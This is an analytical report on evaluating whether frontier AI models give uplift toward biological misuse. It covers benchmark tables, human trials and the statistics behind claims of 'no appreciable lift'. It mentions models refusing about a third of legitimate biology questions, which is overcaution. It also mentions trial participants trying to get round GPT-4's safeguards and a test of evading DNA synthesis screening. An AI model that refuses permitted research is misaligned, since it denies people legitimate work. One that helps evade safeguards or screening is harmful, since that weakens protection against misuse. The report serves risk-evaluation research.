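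SecureBio concluded that the changes were mixed and did not amount to a step change. Its scores exclude questions that the model refused. This is the right choice for measuring capability, but it could distort a comparison if two models refused different questions. Anthropic's RNA results are also uneven, with Opus 4.8 designing sequences less well than two older models. A developer therefore shouldn't treat D as one number. Each biology test has its own b and e, and an average can stay flat while virology scores rise and molecular biology scores fall.

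The formula is more useful for a trend over several years than for a single release, because the growth in G is then large compared with e. But claims of no appreciable lift usually concern a single release.

### GPT-Rosalind: extra biology on the same base

OpenAI has come close to the experiment of training a model with and without biology data. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (OpenAI, April 2026) announced a series of models built for biology, drug discovery and medical research. OpenAI made the June version, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, by further training its general flagship, GPT-5.5, on data related to beneficial life science. The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the two models as comparable outside biology. If that is right, G did not change, so the formula predicts no change in D, and any difference in the biology scores belongs to e.

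The company reports four tests of beneficial capability separately from six tests for its High and Critical thresholds. All scores in the table are percentages.

| Test | OpenAI's purpose | GPT-5.5 | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicinal chemistry | Benefit | 25.1 | 27.5 | +2.4 |
| Genomics and quantitative biology | Benefit | 20.4 | 21.6 | +1.2 |
| LifeSciBench (applied research) | Benefit | 58.8 | 63.4 | +4.6 |
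| Labwork Bench | Benefit | 55.8 | 63.2 | +7.4 |
| ProtocolQA | Threshold | 37.3 | 36.4 | −0.9 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Threshold | 44.1 | 53.3 | +9.2 |
| Biorisk knowledge | Threshold | 78.3 | 81.1 | +2.8 |
| Virology troubleshooting | Threshold | 53.7 | 51.2 | −2.5 |
| Protein binding prediction | Threshold | 0.4 | 3.1 | +2.7 |
| DNA sequence design | Threshold | 13.8 | 13.6 | −0.2 |

The largest gain in the table, 9.2 points, is on TroubleshootingBench, a threshold test. The test has 156 questions, so the gain is about 14 more correct answers. The extra training also raised this score more than extra computing did. GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses roughly ten times the computing budget per answer, reached only 49.6 per cent.

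The second-largest gain is on Labwork Bench, where a model has to work out how changes to a real laboratory protocol affect the result. OpenAI counts Labwork Bench as a measure of benefit and TroubleshootingBench as a measure of risk, but the two test similar skills, and the same training improved both. A developer probably could not have produced one gain without the other.

OpenAI writes in the card that the new model met or exceeded GPT-5.5 on every threshold test except virology, but the card's tables also show it slightly behind on ProtocolQA and DNA design. Both differences are tiny (0.9 points on ProtocolQA is one question out of 108), and OpenAI may have regarded them as ties. But OpenAI gives no margins of error for these scores, so a reader can't tell which of the smaller gains and losses are real.

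OpenAI did not specifically train GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on virology or on creating biological threats, and the model's virology score fell slightly while most of its other scores rose. The choice of training data therefore probably had some influence on where the model improved, but it did not remove the virology capability that GPT-5.5 already had. The specialised model still scored 51.2 per cent, far above OpenAI's threshold of 31 per cent.

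A developer could go further and exclude virology from the training data. The model would lack much of the specialist knowledge, but it could still reason, write code and plan, and with a browser it could look up some of what it had never learned. Filtering therefore mostly lowers e and leaves bG in place.

Later versions are hard to compare with this one. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (October 2026) still separates beneficial tests from threshold tests, but it keeps only four of the six earlier threshold tests and adds four new ones, including one on packaging the shells of a virus used in gene therapy. Trends in protein binding and DNA design therefore can't be followed through the series past June.

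### Protein design by general-purpose models

For a while, training a model on protein data was the sensible way to get it to design proteins. OpenAI trained GPT-4b micro on protein sequences with added information about their evolution and function. Larger versions trained on more data improved predictably on protein tests, but OpenAI warned that computer-only tests are often of limited value because it is unclear whether the gains carry over to the real world.

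In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose models can design proteins by reasoning and writing code. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding across five targets. Specialised models still helped by supplying sequences and choosing candidates. UA.News, summarising a report in *Nature*, put the share of designs that bound at about 11 per cent.

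A protein that binds a chosen target is the starting point for many drugs, and OpenAI also treats knowledge of binding as relevant to misuse. Its GPT-Rosalind-5.5 card includes a test in which the model must pick the one protein that binds from five plausible, near-identical candidates. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4 per cent and GPT-5.5 Pro scored zero. Together with the November results, these scores make it risky to assume that a general model will stay weak in a specialised area because its predecessor was. The two sets of results do not form a trend, because picking a binder is a different task from designing one.

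The November results look like a gain in dual-use capability that came from general capability, since OpenAI describes the GPT-6 models as general-purpose. But the laboratory tests can't establish the cause, because a general-purpose model may still have been trained on a great deal of protein data. Only testing a version trained without that data would show how much the reasoning contributed.

### Limiting who can use the model

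A developer that can't separate dual-use capabilities from general ones can try to control who uses the model. GPT-Rosalind is OpenAI's clearest attempt at this. The company trained the June version not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, though it still refuses requests that would meaningfully help someone make a weapon. OpenAI also left out the automatic monitors that block unsafe answers in real time on its more widely distributed models. Instead, it checks each organisation's research purpose, governance and security before granting access, which it can later revoke. According to OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*, eligible organisations worldwide have been able to apply since September 2026.

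Anthropic also separates its users through Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both companies accept that the capability exists and try to control who gets it. Restricting access can reduce risk a good deal, but it is not evidence that dual-use capability did not rise.

Restricting a specialised model also protects less if a general model is nearly as good. On virology, the widely distributed GPT-5.5 scored higher than the restricted GPT-Rosalind-5.5, so keeping that ability from the wrong people depended mostly on GPT-5.5's safeguards. Safeguards on general models can also block legitimate use. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) found that Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 refused about a third of the legitimate biology questions in one test set, while Gemini 3.5 and o4-mini refused none.

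### Research gains that short tests can miss

D and G may also both be too narrow. Most automated tests require only an answer or a short piece of work, and even a long human trial may last only a day or two, whereas a research project can take months. A new model might answer exam questions no better than its predecessor but be able to run an analysis unattended for three days, detect that it has gone wrong and start again. A team using it could do far more work in a year, but the short tests would miss this gain and show no rise in D or G.

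Anthropic described a gain of this sort when it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It reported that Mythos 5, with only high-level human input, trained a model that outperformed one recently published in *Science* and was a hundred times smaller. The company had not yet published the details, and one success is little evidence of how often such projects fail. But troubleshooting questions probably wouldn't reveal that a model could do this.

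The company has since relied on longer tasks to tell models apart, as when it ranked Opus 5 below Mythos 5. The results supported a reassuring conclusion about Opus 5, the new model. But longer tasks can also reveal a rise in capability that shorter tests missed, and a developer that relies on them for reassurance has to accept that evidence too.

OpenAI has also started to test longer work. Turner reports that a company called Sequitur Research tested GPT-6.2 Astra in a simulation of a laboratory project that would take several weeks. The model had to design the experiments, operate instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data without further human guidance. OpenAI also used 21 unpublished results from seven academics to test whether the model could predict which hypotheses an experiment would support. Dropping bad hypotheses early would save both scientists and attackers a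 lot of laboratory time.

These tests measure something closer to research productivity than a quiz does, but their results are harder to interpret. There are only twenty-one results, and OpenAI does not yet have a threshold of concern for the laboratory simulation. Without one, a developer could call almost any score unremarkable.

### Why general gains may not become misuse

There are serious reasons to doubt that better general models lead to many more weapons. A person who wants to misuse biology needs materials, equipment, practical skill and time, and often helpers who will keep quiet. A chatbot supplies none of these directly. Suppose that reading, planning and analysis take up 20 per cent of a project and laboratory work the rest. A model that halves the time for the first part shortens the project by only 10 per cent, and even a perfect assistant could save no more than 20 per cent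 this way.

In explaining one of its thresholds, OpenAI points out that a single step with a low success rate can limit a whole project because errors compound. If one physical step works only one time in ten and no model can improve it, the chance of finishing in a single attempt stays at or below 10 per cent, however good the model becomes at everything else. A small laboratory trial that Anthropic ran in 2024 found no uplift, which is at least consistent with this view.

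Recent models also have weaknesses in the thinking part. OpenAI asked two leading experts in pandemic science to test whether a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards would come up with dangerous ideas when given minimal, open-ended prompts. Turner quotes their verdict that it "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". This was a pilot in which the experts imitated someone without specialised knowledge, so it doesn't show what a specialist with a definite plan could get from the model.

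The argument from physical barriers is strongest for a lone novice. A well-funded team may already have a laboratory and trained staff, and may lack the scarce expertise described in Anthropic's CB-2 threshold. Better models can also reduce some of the physical work. If half of the laboratory time in the example goes on repeating failed experiments, and better troubleshooting halves the repeats, the project becomes 20 per cent shorter. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 improved most at troubleshooting. Organisational barriers may also weaken, because a team that needs fewer people has fewer to recruit and keep quiet.

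Because of physical and organisational barriers, an 8-point rise on a biology test will probably increase successful attacks by much less than the score might suggest. The barriers are no reason to deny the rise itself. A developer that relies on them is making a claim about real-world risk, which needs evidence about laboratories and attackers as well as test scores.

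## What test results must show before "no appreciable lift" is justified

A developer cannot safely test whether a model helps someone make a weapon, so it uses a proxy test, a harmless or partial task that should need the same abilities. It tries to get the model's best performance, records a score, compares that score with another model's or with people's, and draws a conclusion. A mistake at any of these steps can affect the published claim. Some mistakes make the new model look weaker than it is and others stronger, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

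### From the proxy test to the score

A written test can overstate how much a model would help a beginner. Experts write the questions for tests such as the Virology Capabilities Test in technical language, but a novice with a failed experiment may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The test can also understate the help available, because the model usually gets one attempt at each question, while a determined person could spend hours asking follow-up questions and checking one model's answers against another's. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested people who worked this way.

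Poor elicitation, such as weak prompts, too few attempts or a lack of useful tools, lowers a model's score. Refusals can lower it too, as when Zhang and colleagues gave models a long virology task to do alone and scored every refusal as zero.

Testers comparing an old model with a new one need to put equal effort into both. If a team has spent a year learning to prompt the old model and a week on the new one, the measured gap will probably be too small. The gap will be too large if some of the test's answers were in the new model's training data but not the old one's.

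A test is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it can no longer measure a gain. If 5 of a test's 100 questions have wrong answers in the key, a perfect model would score about 95. If the old model scores 93 and the new one 94, the developer can truthfully report a gain of one point, even if the new model is far better at problems harder than any in the test. Very hard tests can also miss gains, because scores stay near zero. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4 per cent on OpenAI's protein binding test, and a later model could get much better at easier versions of that task without scoring higher.

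When models did worse than experts on biology tests, a developer could treat a low score as a sign that a model posed little risk. Models now beat experts on most of these tests, according to a METR (2026) post by one of the people who ran Hong and colleagues' trial. OpenAI's o3 had already outscored 94 per cent of virologists on questions in their own specialities. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61 per cent on the virology test, which leaves room for higher scores, so the test can still show that a new model has improved, but it can no longer show that a leading model is too weak to worry about.

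### Why finding no difference does not show that there is none

Suppose a new model answers 60 per cent of 300 biology questions correctly and its predecessor answers 57 per cent, which is 180 questions against 171. The 300 questions are a sample of all those the developer could have asked, and another 300 would have given a somewhat different gap. If the two scores are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

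√(0.60 × 0.40 / 300 + 0.57 × 0.43 / 300) ≈ 0.040, or 4.0 points.

The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured 3-point gap, from about −5 to +11 points. Roughly speaking, true differences within this range fit the data.

An ordinary significance test checks whether this interval includes zero. It does, so the developer could report "no statistically significant difference". But the interval also includes a rise of 10 points, and the data give no more reason to rule out that rise than a fall of 4 points.

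To justify "no appreciable lift", the developer needs an equivalence margin, which is the largest difference that will still count as no meaningful difference, fixed before the test. Since the claim is about a rise, the upper end of the interval has to lie below the margin. With a margin of 5 points, an upper end of +11 is far too high. The developer can't claim a lift either, because the interval includes zero, so the result settles nothing. (Statisticians often use a 90 per cent interval for this purpose, because each end is a separate one-sided test. Here it runs from about −4 to +10, and the conclusion is the same.)

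Other invented intervals would support other conclusions, again with a margin of 5 points:

| 95% interval for the difference | What the developer can say |
|---|---|
| −5 to +11 | Neither a lift nor the absence of an appreciable one |
| −2 to +4 | No appreciable lift |
| +1 to +4 | A real gain, smaller than the margin |
| +2 to +9 | A real gain, possibly an appreciable one |
| +6 to +12 | An appreciable lift |

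A developer that relies on a significance test is more likely to find "no significant difference" if it asks fewer questions, because a small sample can fail to detect a large effect. If the developer must instead show that any effect falls within an equivalence margin, asking fewer questions widens the confidence interval and makes "no appreciable lift" harder to support, which gives the developer a reason to run a bigger test.

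In the example, 300 questions are too few to rule out a 5-point lift even if the two models tie. If both scored 60 per cent, the interval would run from about −8 to +8 points, so the new model would have to score roughly 3 points lower than the old one before the developer could rule out that lift. Some real tests are smaller, such as ProtocolQA, which has 108 questions. For two models scoring around 37 per cent on it, the same method gives an uncertainty of about 13 points either way. Running each question many times makes the score on those questions steadier but does not remove the uncertainty that comes from having so few of them.

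Pairing the questions helps a good deal. Both models normally take the same test, and a question that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other, so the developer can look only at the questions on which they differ. Suppose both models get 156 questions right and both miss 105. The new model alone gets 24 right and the old model alone gets 15. The gap is still 9 questions, or 3 points, but the standard error is now

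√(24 + 15 − 9²/300) / 300 ≈ 0.021, or 2.1 points.

The interval narrows to about −1 to +7, half its previous width, but its upper end still exceeds the 5-point margin. If the gap and the rate of disagreement stayed the same, the developer would need about 1,240 paired questions to bring the upper end down to 5, or about 4,700 questions without pairing. Pairing requires no extra testing, but it does require the results for each question, so a reader who has only the two percentages can't do the calculation.

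The margin has to come from a judgement about risk. OpenAI wrote after its 2024 trial of GPT-4 that it had found it difficult to translate scores into a threshold for meaningful risk. Even a margin that looks small may matter, because small gains on single steps compound over a long project. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, criticising the same trial, argued that with bioweapons "even a tiny effect could literally be world-changing". Taken literally, that would rule out any margin above zero, and no finite test can show that a difference is exactly zero. The developer therefore has to name a margin and defend it before seeing the results. Otherwise it could choose a margin to fit them, such as 12 points for an interval that ends at 11.

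### The GPT-4 trial and the dispute over its statistics

For that trial, OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The biologists with GPT-4 used a research version that answered dangerous questions directly. The students with GPT-4 used the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get round its safeguards. Everyone worked alone for up to five hours on five written tasks about different stages of creating a biological threat. An outside specialist marked the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4, and a second specialist checked the marks.

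On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Completeness rose by 0.82 and 0.41 points respectively. OpenAI found no sign that people worked faster or devised more original methods, and it called the accuracy gain "at most a mild uplift".

The trial was too small to establish the upper limit that "at most" implies. Each group was split in half, with only about 25 people in each half, and OpenAI acknowledged that the trial could detect only very large effects. OpenAI also tested GPT-4 without web browsing or data analysis, tools it said could have made the model noticeably more useful.

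The dispute was about a correction for multiple comparisons. A researcher who runs many tests will probably find a few "significant" results by luck. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. For example, five measures, five tasks and two groups would make 50 comparisons and lower the threshold to 0.001. After its correction, OpenAI found nothing significant. It added in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had assessed only that measure and so had not needed to correct.

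Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reports that critics objected mainly to this correction. They had a good case, because the trial was meant to find out whether GPT-4 makes people better at these tasks, and a single test of total accuracy comes close to answering that. The correction is better suited to a researcher searching 50 results for anything interesting. It reduces false alarms but makes real effects easier to miss, and OpenAI itself wrote that false negatives may be much worse than false positives when assessing model risk.

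If a developer claims that none of ten tests shows an appreciable lift, all ten intervals must end below the margin. This requirement already makes false reassurance less likely, so the developer does not need to correct for multiple tests.

Even an undisputed statistically significant result would not have shown whether a difference of 0.88 points matters. OpenAI tried to find out by counting the answers that scored at least 8 out of 10. On almost every task, more people reached that score with GPT-4 than without it, but again the differences were not statistically significant. As Walsh explains, the marking also gave no credit for later steps to someone who missed an early one, so a nearly complete plan could score as badly as a worthless one.

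RAND, an American research institute, published a smaller study in the same month. Fifteen teams of three planned an imaginary attack, some with a chatbot and some without, and RAND found no significant difference between them. Walsh quotes its conclusion that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by anyone other than a state, and suggests that this may be an overstatement because the study measured only planning. The conclusion also treats a failure to detect a difference as proof that there is none. Partway through, RAND added a team with extensive experience of language models, and it scored almost twice as high as the comparable teams. When results depend that much on who is in a team, fifteen teams are too few to rule out an effect of the model.

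### A randomised trial in a real laboratory

Hong and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation Active Site, ran the largest laboratory trial of this kind between June and August 2025. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Participants received safety training and four hours of practice with language models, but no protocols or equipment instructions. The staff who assessed the work did not know who had used AI.

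The AI group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. These included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 from the start, and GPT-5 from 7 August. The five tasks used harmless materials and together modelled the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was whether a person completed all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production.

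| Task | With AI | Internet only | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 (−9.9 to +6.9) |
| Pipetting | 81.8% | 77.6% | +4.2 (−8.6 to +16.9) |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | +13.6 (−1.8 to +28.1) |
| Molecular cloning | 15.6% | 18.4% | −2.8 (−14.9 to +9.2) |
| Virus production | 18.2% | 11.8% | +6.3 (−5.2 to +17.8) |
| RNA measurement | 10.4% | 6.6% | +3.8 (−5.6 to +13.4) |

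Four people in the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with five in the other group. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant, and every interval includes zero. But every interval extends well above 5 points, so the trial does not establish "no appreciable lift" for any task if the margin is 5 points.

With a margin of 10 points, the result for the core tasks would pass, because its interval ends at +6.9. But percentage points can be misleading when so few people succeed. A rise of 5 points from 6.6 per cent would mean about 76 per cent more successful novices. The interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI having more than doubled the success rate. A developer using a trial like this has to decide in advance whether its margin is a difference or a ratio.

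Hong and colleagues designed the trial to detect a benefit, not to show that there was none. They chose the sample size by assuming that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks, but the tasks proved much harder than they expected. At the internet group's actual success rate, they estimate that the trial had a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

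Some other measures favoured AI. The AI group succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7 per cent of the AI group completed that task, compared with 62.5 per cent of the others, a significant difference. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In a statistical model that pooled all five tasks, the AI group's estimated success rate on a typical task was 1.42 times that of the others, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The team added this analysis because completion rates were so low, so it deserves less weight than the measures they had registered in advance. Together, the results look more like a modest benefit than no benefit, but they don't rule out either.

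Active Site wrote in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the main result "gives us some confidence there was not a large effect", which is about as much as the data support. The paper's abstract goes a little further, saying that the models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex procedures. Without a margin, readers can't tell how large an increase would have been substantial.

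A trial with people measures what they get from a model, which may be much less than the model could give. In the AI group, 40 per cent never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help with troubleshooting. Participants who used the models more heavily did no better at cell culture. According to METR, a trial may understate a model's real-world effect because people can be slow to learn how to use it, as in this case, and because other companies later build tools on it. The trial also left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, so succeeding in it is well short of completing a whole project.

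Few developers could run such a trial for each release. The trial cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out while it was under way. METR's post therefore proposes trials about twice a year, to check whether developers are still interpreting the quick tests used for each release correctly.

### Wrong advice, or clumsy hands?

Many people attributed the trial's result to the novices' lack of tacit knowledge. Researchers at SecureBio and RAND checked this explanation against the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) report on the cloning task in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* The task begins with a step that needs only a computer. Before starting work at the bench, participants had to choose a suitable method and pick the right materials from a supplied set.

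In the AI group, 60 people requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones. Only 12 went on to complete the task, which suggested that most had failed at the bench. But many had requested several items that included the right ones. The researchers later found that, in their last attempt, 27 people had used the wrong materials and another four the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41 per cent rather than 21.

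The models often gave incorrect advice, so part of the low uplift may have come from mistakes that later models can correct rather than from a fixed limit on what text can teach. Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written prompts better.

If all 60 had chosen correctly and 41 per cent of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group, or 32 per cent, would have completed the task, compared with 18 per cent of the internet group. This calculation is optimistic because the people who chose the right materials may also have been better at laboratory work, and Rodriguez and colleagues accept that the others might have failed at that stage anyway. Only a new trial could measure the uplift from newer models, but the reanalysis makes it unsafe to cite the 2025 result as evidence about a model released in late 2026.

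### Large gains on computer-based tasks

Zhang and colleagues, mostly at the data company Scale AI and at SecureBio, studied much the same generation of models and found a large effect. They gave 57 novices eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants worked either with o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and other models, or with only the internet. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions, alternating between the two conditions. The other 47, who could program, did longer coding and design tasks under just one of them.

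The study reports that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is an odds ratio, which compares the ratio of right to wrong answers, not the share of answers that were right. Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, or roughly 3.4 times. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1 per cent with the internet and 27.7 per cent with models, while experts without AI scored 22.2 per cent.

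The models often did better alone than novices did using them. On a molecular biology test, novices with models scored 25.3 per cent, while the best model alone scored 49.2. People were not getting all the models could provide, so a developer that ran only a human trial would have underestimated the models' abilities. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of difficult questions from many fields, the novices beat the best model, 27.8 per cent to 21.1, though a few people had found its questions online.

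The choice of baseline also mattered. On one long virology task, the internet group scored 58.2 per cent and the AI group 53.4. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the main scientific paper on the subject, so nobody had to search for it. They suspect this removed most of the advantage of having a model.

Zhang and colleagues' result probably differs from Hong and colleagues' for several reasons. In a written test, a novice can submit the model's answer, but in a laboratory someone has to carry it out. The written test also counts each question separately, while the laboratory trial's main measure required success at three difficult tasks. Finally, the laboratory group without AI had eight weeks and unlimited attempts, enough for more than half to learn cell culture from sources such as YouTube, whereas people without models in Zhang and colleagues' study hardly improved with time.

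Chance may also account for part of the gap. At a starting accuracy of 5 per cent, the lower end of Zhang and colleagues' interval is about 2.4 times the accuracy, which is below the 2.62 upper end of Hong and colleagues' interval for the core tasks. The two studies measured different things, so neither refutes the other. A developer could make AI look almost useless to novices by citing only the laboratory trial, or transformative by citing only the computer-based study.

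| Study | Models | Participants | Task | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4, from 2023 | 100 biologists and students | Written answers, up to 5 hours | Accuracy up 0.88 and 0.25 out of 10 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Mainly early to mid-2025 | 57 novices | Computer-based tasks, up to 13 hours | About 5% to over 17% correct |
| Hong and colleagues | Mid-2025, with GPT-5 from August | 153 novices | Laboratory work, 8 weeks | 5.2% completed, against 6.6% without |

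None of these studies tested anything close to GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

### A formal rule for reaching a verdict

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) sets out a rule for reaching a verdict from data. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The team, from Amazon and a partner firm, Nemesys Insights, tried the rule on a pre-release model with 527 novices, about 140 of them in biology. The novices wrote attack plans but did not carry them out. Experts graded the plans without knowing whether the writer had used the model.

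One group planned with only the internet, a second had the model from the start, and a third planned without it for a day and then revised the plan with it on another. The team could then make two comparisons, one of plans written from scratch and one of revised plans. Under the rule, the model provides "material uplift" if at least one measure of plan quality improves in both comparisons, each time by a statistically significant amount after a Bonferroni correction and by at least 10 per cent of the measure's scale. The team would declare uplift overall only if the model also passed tests of expert-level instruction, of how often it gave technical instruction, and of how likely the plans were to succeed.

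For biology, the team found no material uplift, although experts rated 19 per cent of the model-assisted plans as having expert-level instruction. Only the radiological plans passed every test. Amazon then changed the model's training and content filters and tested it again. Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

The rule usefully fixes the baseline, the kind of user and the minimum effect before anyone sees the data, so a critic can check the verdict against it. Its main weakness is that it counts a result that misses significance as below the threshold. The team uses the 10 per cent figure as a minimum for declaring uplift, not as an equivalence margin that the interval must stay under. Small samples, noisy data and the Bonferroni correction therefore all make the team more likely to judge the model to be below the threshold.

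Suppose the model's true effect on one measure is exactly 10 per cent of the scale in both comparisons. By chance, the measured effect will fall below 10 per cent about half the time in each, so the model will meet the size requirement in both only about a quarter of the time, if the two are roughly independent. The significance requirement can only lower that chance. Having several measures raises it, because the model needs to meet the requirements on only one, but estimating by how much requires a power calculation.

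Requiring both kinds of improvement is also questionable, because an attacker could use the model in whichever way helps more. A model that was very good at writing plans from scratch but poor at revising them would pass as safe. Gupta and colleagues found significant changes in opposite directions in at least one field, so this could happen. The revision comparison, on the other hand, can overstate uplift. Nobody revised a plan without the model, so any improvement from an extra four hours' work counts as uplift.

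The test of whether plans would succeed depends heavily on how the team combined the experts' opinions. For biological plans, technical experts put the average chance of mass casualties at 2.6 per cent, while specialists in terrorist operations put it at 19.6 per cent. The rule compares the lower figure with a threshold of 4 per cent. The biological plans would have exceeded that threshold if the rule had used the higher figure or an average of the two. The threshold comes from a database of 89 past plots, four of which caused at least ten casualties. None caused the 100 casualties that the study otherwise uses to define a serious attack.

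The framework would be suitable for claims of no lift if the team kept the 10 per cent figure but required the upper end of the interval to fall below it on every measure, in both comparisons. Some results that now count as below the threshold would then count as inconclusive. The stricter rule would also strengthen the retest of the radiological plans, because under the present rule a smaller retest would have been more likely to clear the model whether or not Amazon's changes had worked.

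## A worked case: the launch of Claude Opus 5 in July 2026

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026, it had to judge whether the new model posed a greater biological risk than Mythos 5, then its strongest model. The two models' automated scores were nearly equal. Anthropic had run no human trials of Opus 5 and had set no equivalence margin. It ranked Opus 5 lower mainly because of how the two models behaved on long research tasks, and the one example it described in detail consists of three runs.

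### Two comparison models in one announcement

In the release post, Anthropic claimed that Opus 5 "does not advance the frontier in risky, dual-use capabilities" and reported that it beat Opus 4.8 on every life-science evaluation. The two statements are compatible because the first compares Opus 5 with Mythos 5, not Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported gains of about 10 points in organic chemistry and 7.7 points in predicting how changes to a protein's sequence affect its function.

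The two claims also rest on different tests. The life-science evaluations, which Anthropic reports in the system card's chapter on capabilities, measure how useful the model is to scientists. The claim about dual-use capabilities rests on separate tests in the chapter on catastrophic risk. The two sets differ more in purpose than in the abilities they measure, because knowing what a change to a protein will do is useful in both kinds of work.

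All five automated tests in the risk chapter concern biology, and Anthropic held no red-teaming sessions on chemical weapons for Opus 5. It relied on monitoring and on classifiers that block chemical weapons content that has no legitimate use. Yet "dual-use capabilities" could be read to include chemistry, where Opus 5 made the larger of those two gains.

### Scores level with Mythos 5

On the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), Opus 5 scored 0.59, Mythos 5 scored 0.56 and Opus 4.8 scored 0.47. If the test has about 300 questions and the scores are treated as independent samples, the 12-point gain over Opus 4.8 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 4 to 20 points, so it is very probably real. The 3-point lead over Mythos 5 has an interval of about −5 to +11, so this test alone can't rule out that Opus 5 is better than Mythos 5.

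Anthropic reports the best score from several snapshots, which may have slightly inflated Opus 5's results, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be a little too high. If the company did the same for Mythos 5, the effect roughly cancels out when the two models are compared.

Opus 5 also scored 0.802 and 0.872 on two long virology tasks. Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable, and the first is so close to 0.80 that another attempt could easily have fallen below it. On the DNA Synthesis Screening Evasion test, the model passed for seven of ten pathogens, about the same as Opus 4.8 and short of the ten that Anthropic treats as a low level of concern.

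Opus 5 did slightly better than Mythos 5 on the sequence-design test overall. Anthropic runs this test because designing sequences is an early step in many possible threats. On the RNA task, which 57 people had also attempted, Opus 5's average score was above the 75th percentile of the human participants, both for designing sequences and for predicting how those sequences would perform. It was about level with Mythos 5 at design and somewhat better at prediction. Anthropic called this "a modest improvement over Mythos 5", but concludes in the same card that Opus 5 does not push the frontier beyond that model. The two statements are consistent only if "the frontier" means an overall judgement across many skills, since Opus 5 did advance it slightly on this one.

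The scores may also understate what these models can do. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the people who did the RNA task had resources worth two to ten times those given to Mythos 5.1. Opus 5 had the same limits as Mythos 5.1, two hours of tool use and a million tokens of text. Higher limits might raise every model's score, so the limits affect the comparison with people more than the ranking of Opus 5 and Mythos 5.

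| Evidence | Opus 5 compared with Mythos 5 | Amount of testing |
|---|---|---|
| VCT | 0.59 against 0.56 | One set of questions |
| RNA design and prediction | Level at design, better at prediction | Eight attempts each |
| RNA task, building on earlier graded attempts | Slightly worse on every measure but one | Eight attempts each |
| Predicting whether virus shells assemble | Equal or better in all five conditions | Eight attempts each per condition |
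| Protein-design campaign | Two failures against one success | Two runs against one |

The models are also similar in general ability. On Anthropic's index of overall capability, which combines dozens of benchmarks, Opus 5 scored 162.1 and Mythos 5 scored 161.3, a difference well within the margin of error.

### Three protein-design runs

For the protein-design campaign, Anthropic gave each model 24 hours and $10,000 to plan and carry out a project without human help. The goal was to design 30 proteins that would bind GDF-8, which regulates muscle growth, but not its near-identical relative GDF-11. Mythos 5 did this once and delivered all 30 designs, ranked and checked.

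An early snapshot of Opus 5 attempted the task twice, at different effort settings. In one run it stopped trying to distinguish the two proteins and delivered 17 unranked designs. In the other it delivered no designs and produced no output at all in the last eight hours. Anthropic reports that the snapshot repeatedly got stuck in loops of checking its own work.

Mythos 5's single success shows that it can finish such a campaign, but Opus 5's two failures are only weak evidence that it cannot. A model that finished half of its campaigns would fail twice in a row a quarter of the time, and one that finished 70 per cent would do so 9 per cent of the time. If both models finished one campaign in three, the chance of this exact result would be 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or about 15 per cent.

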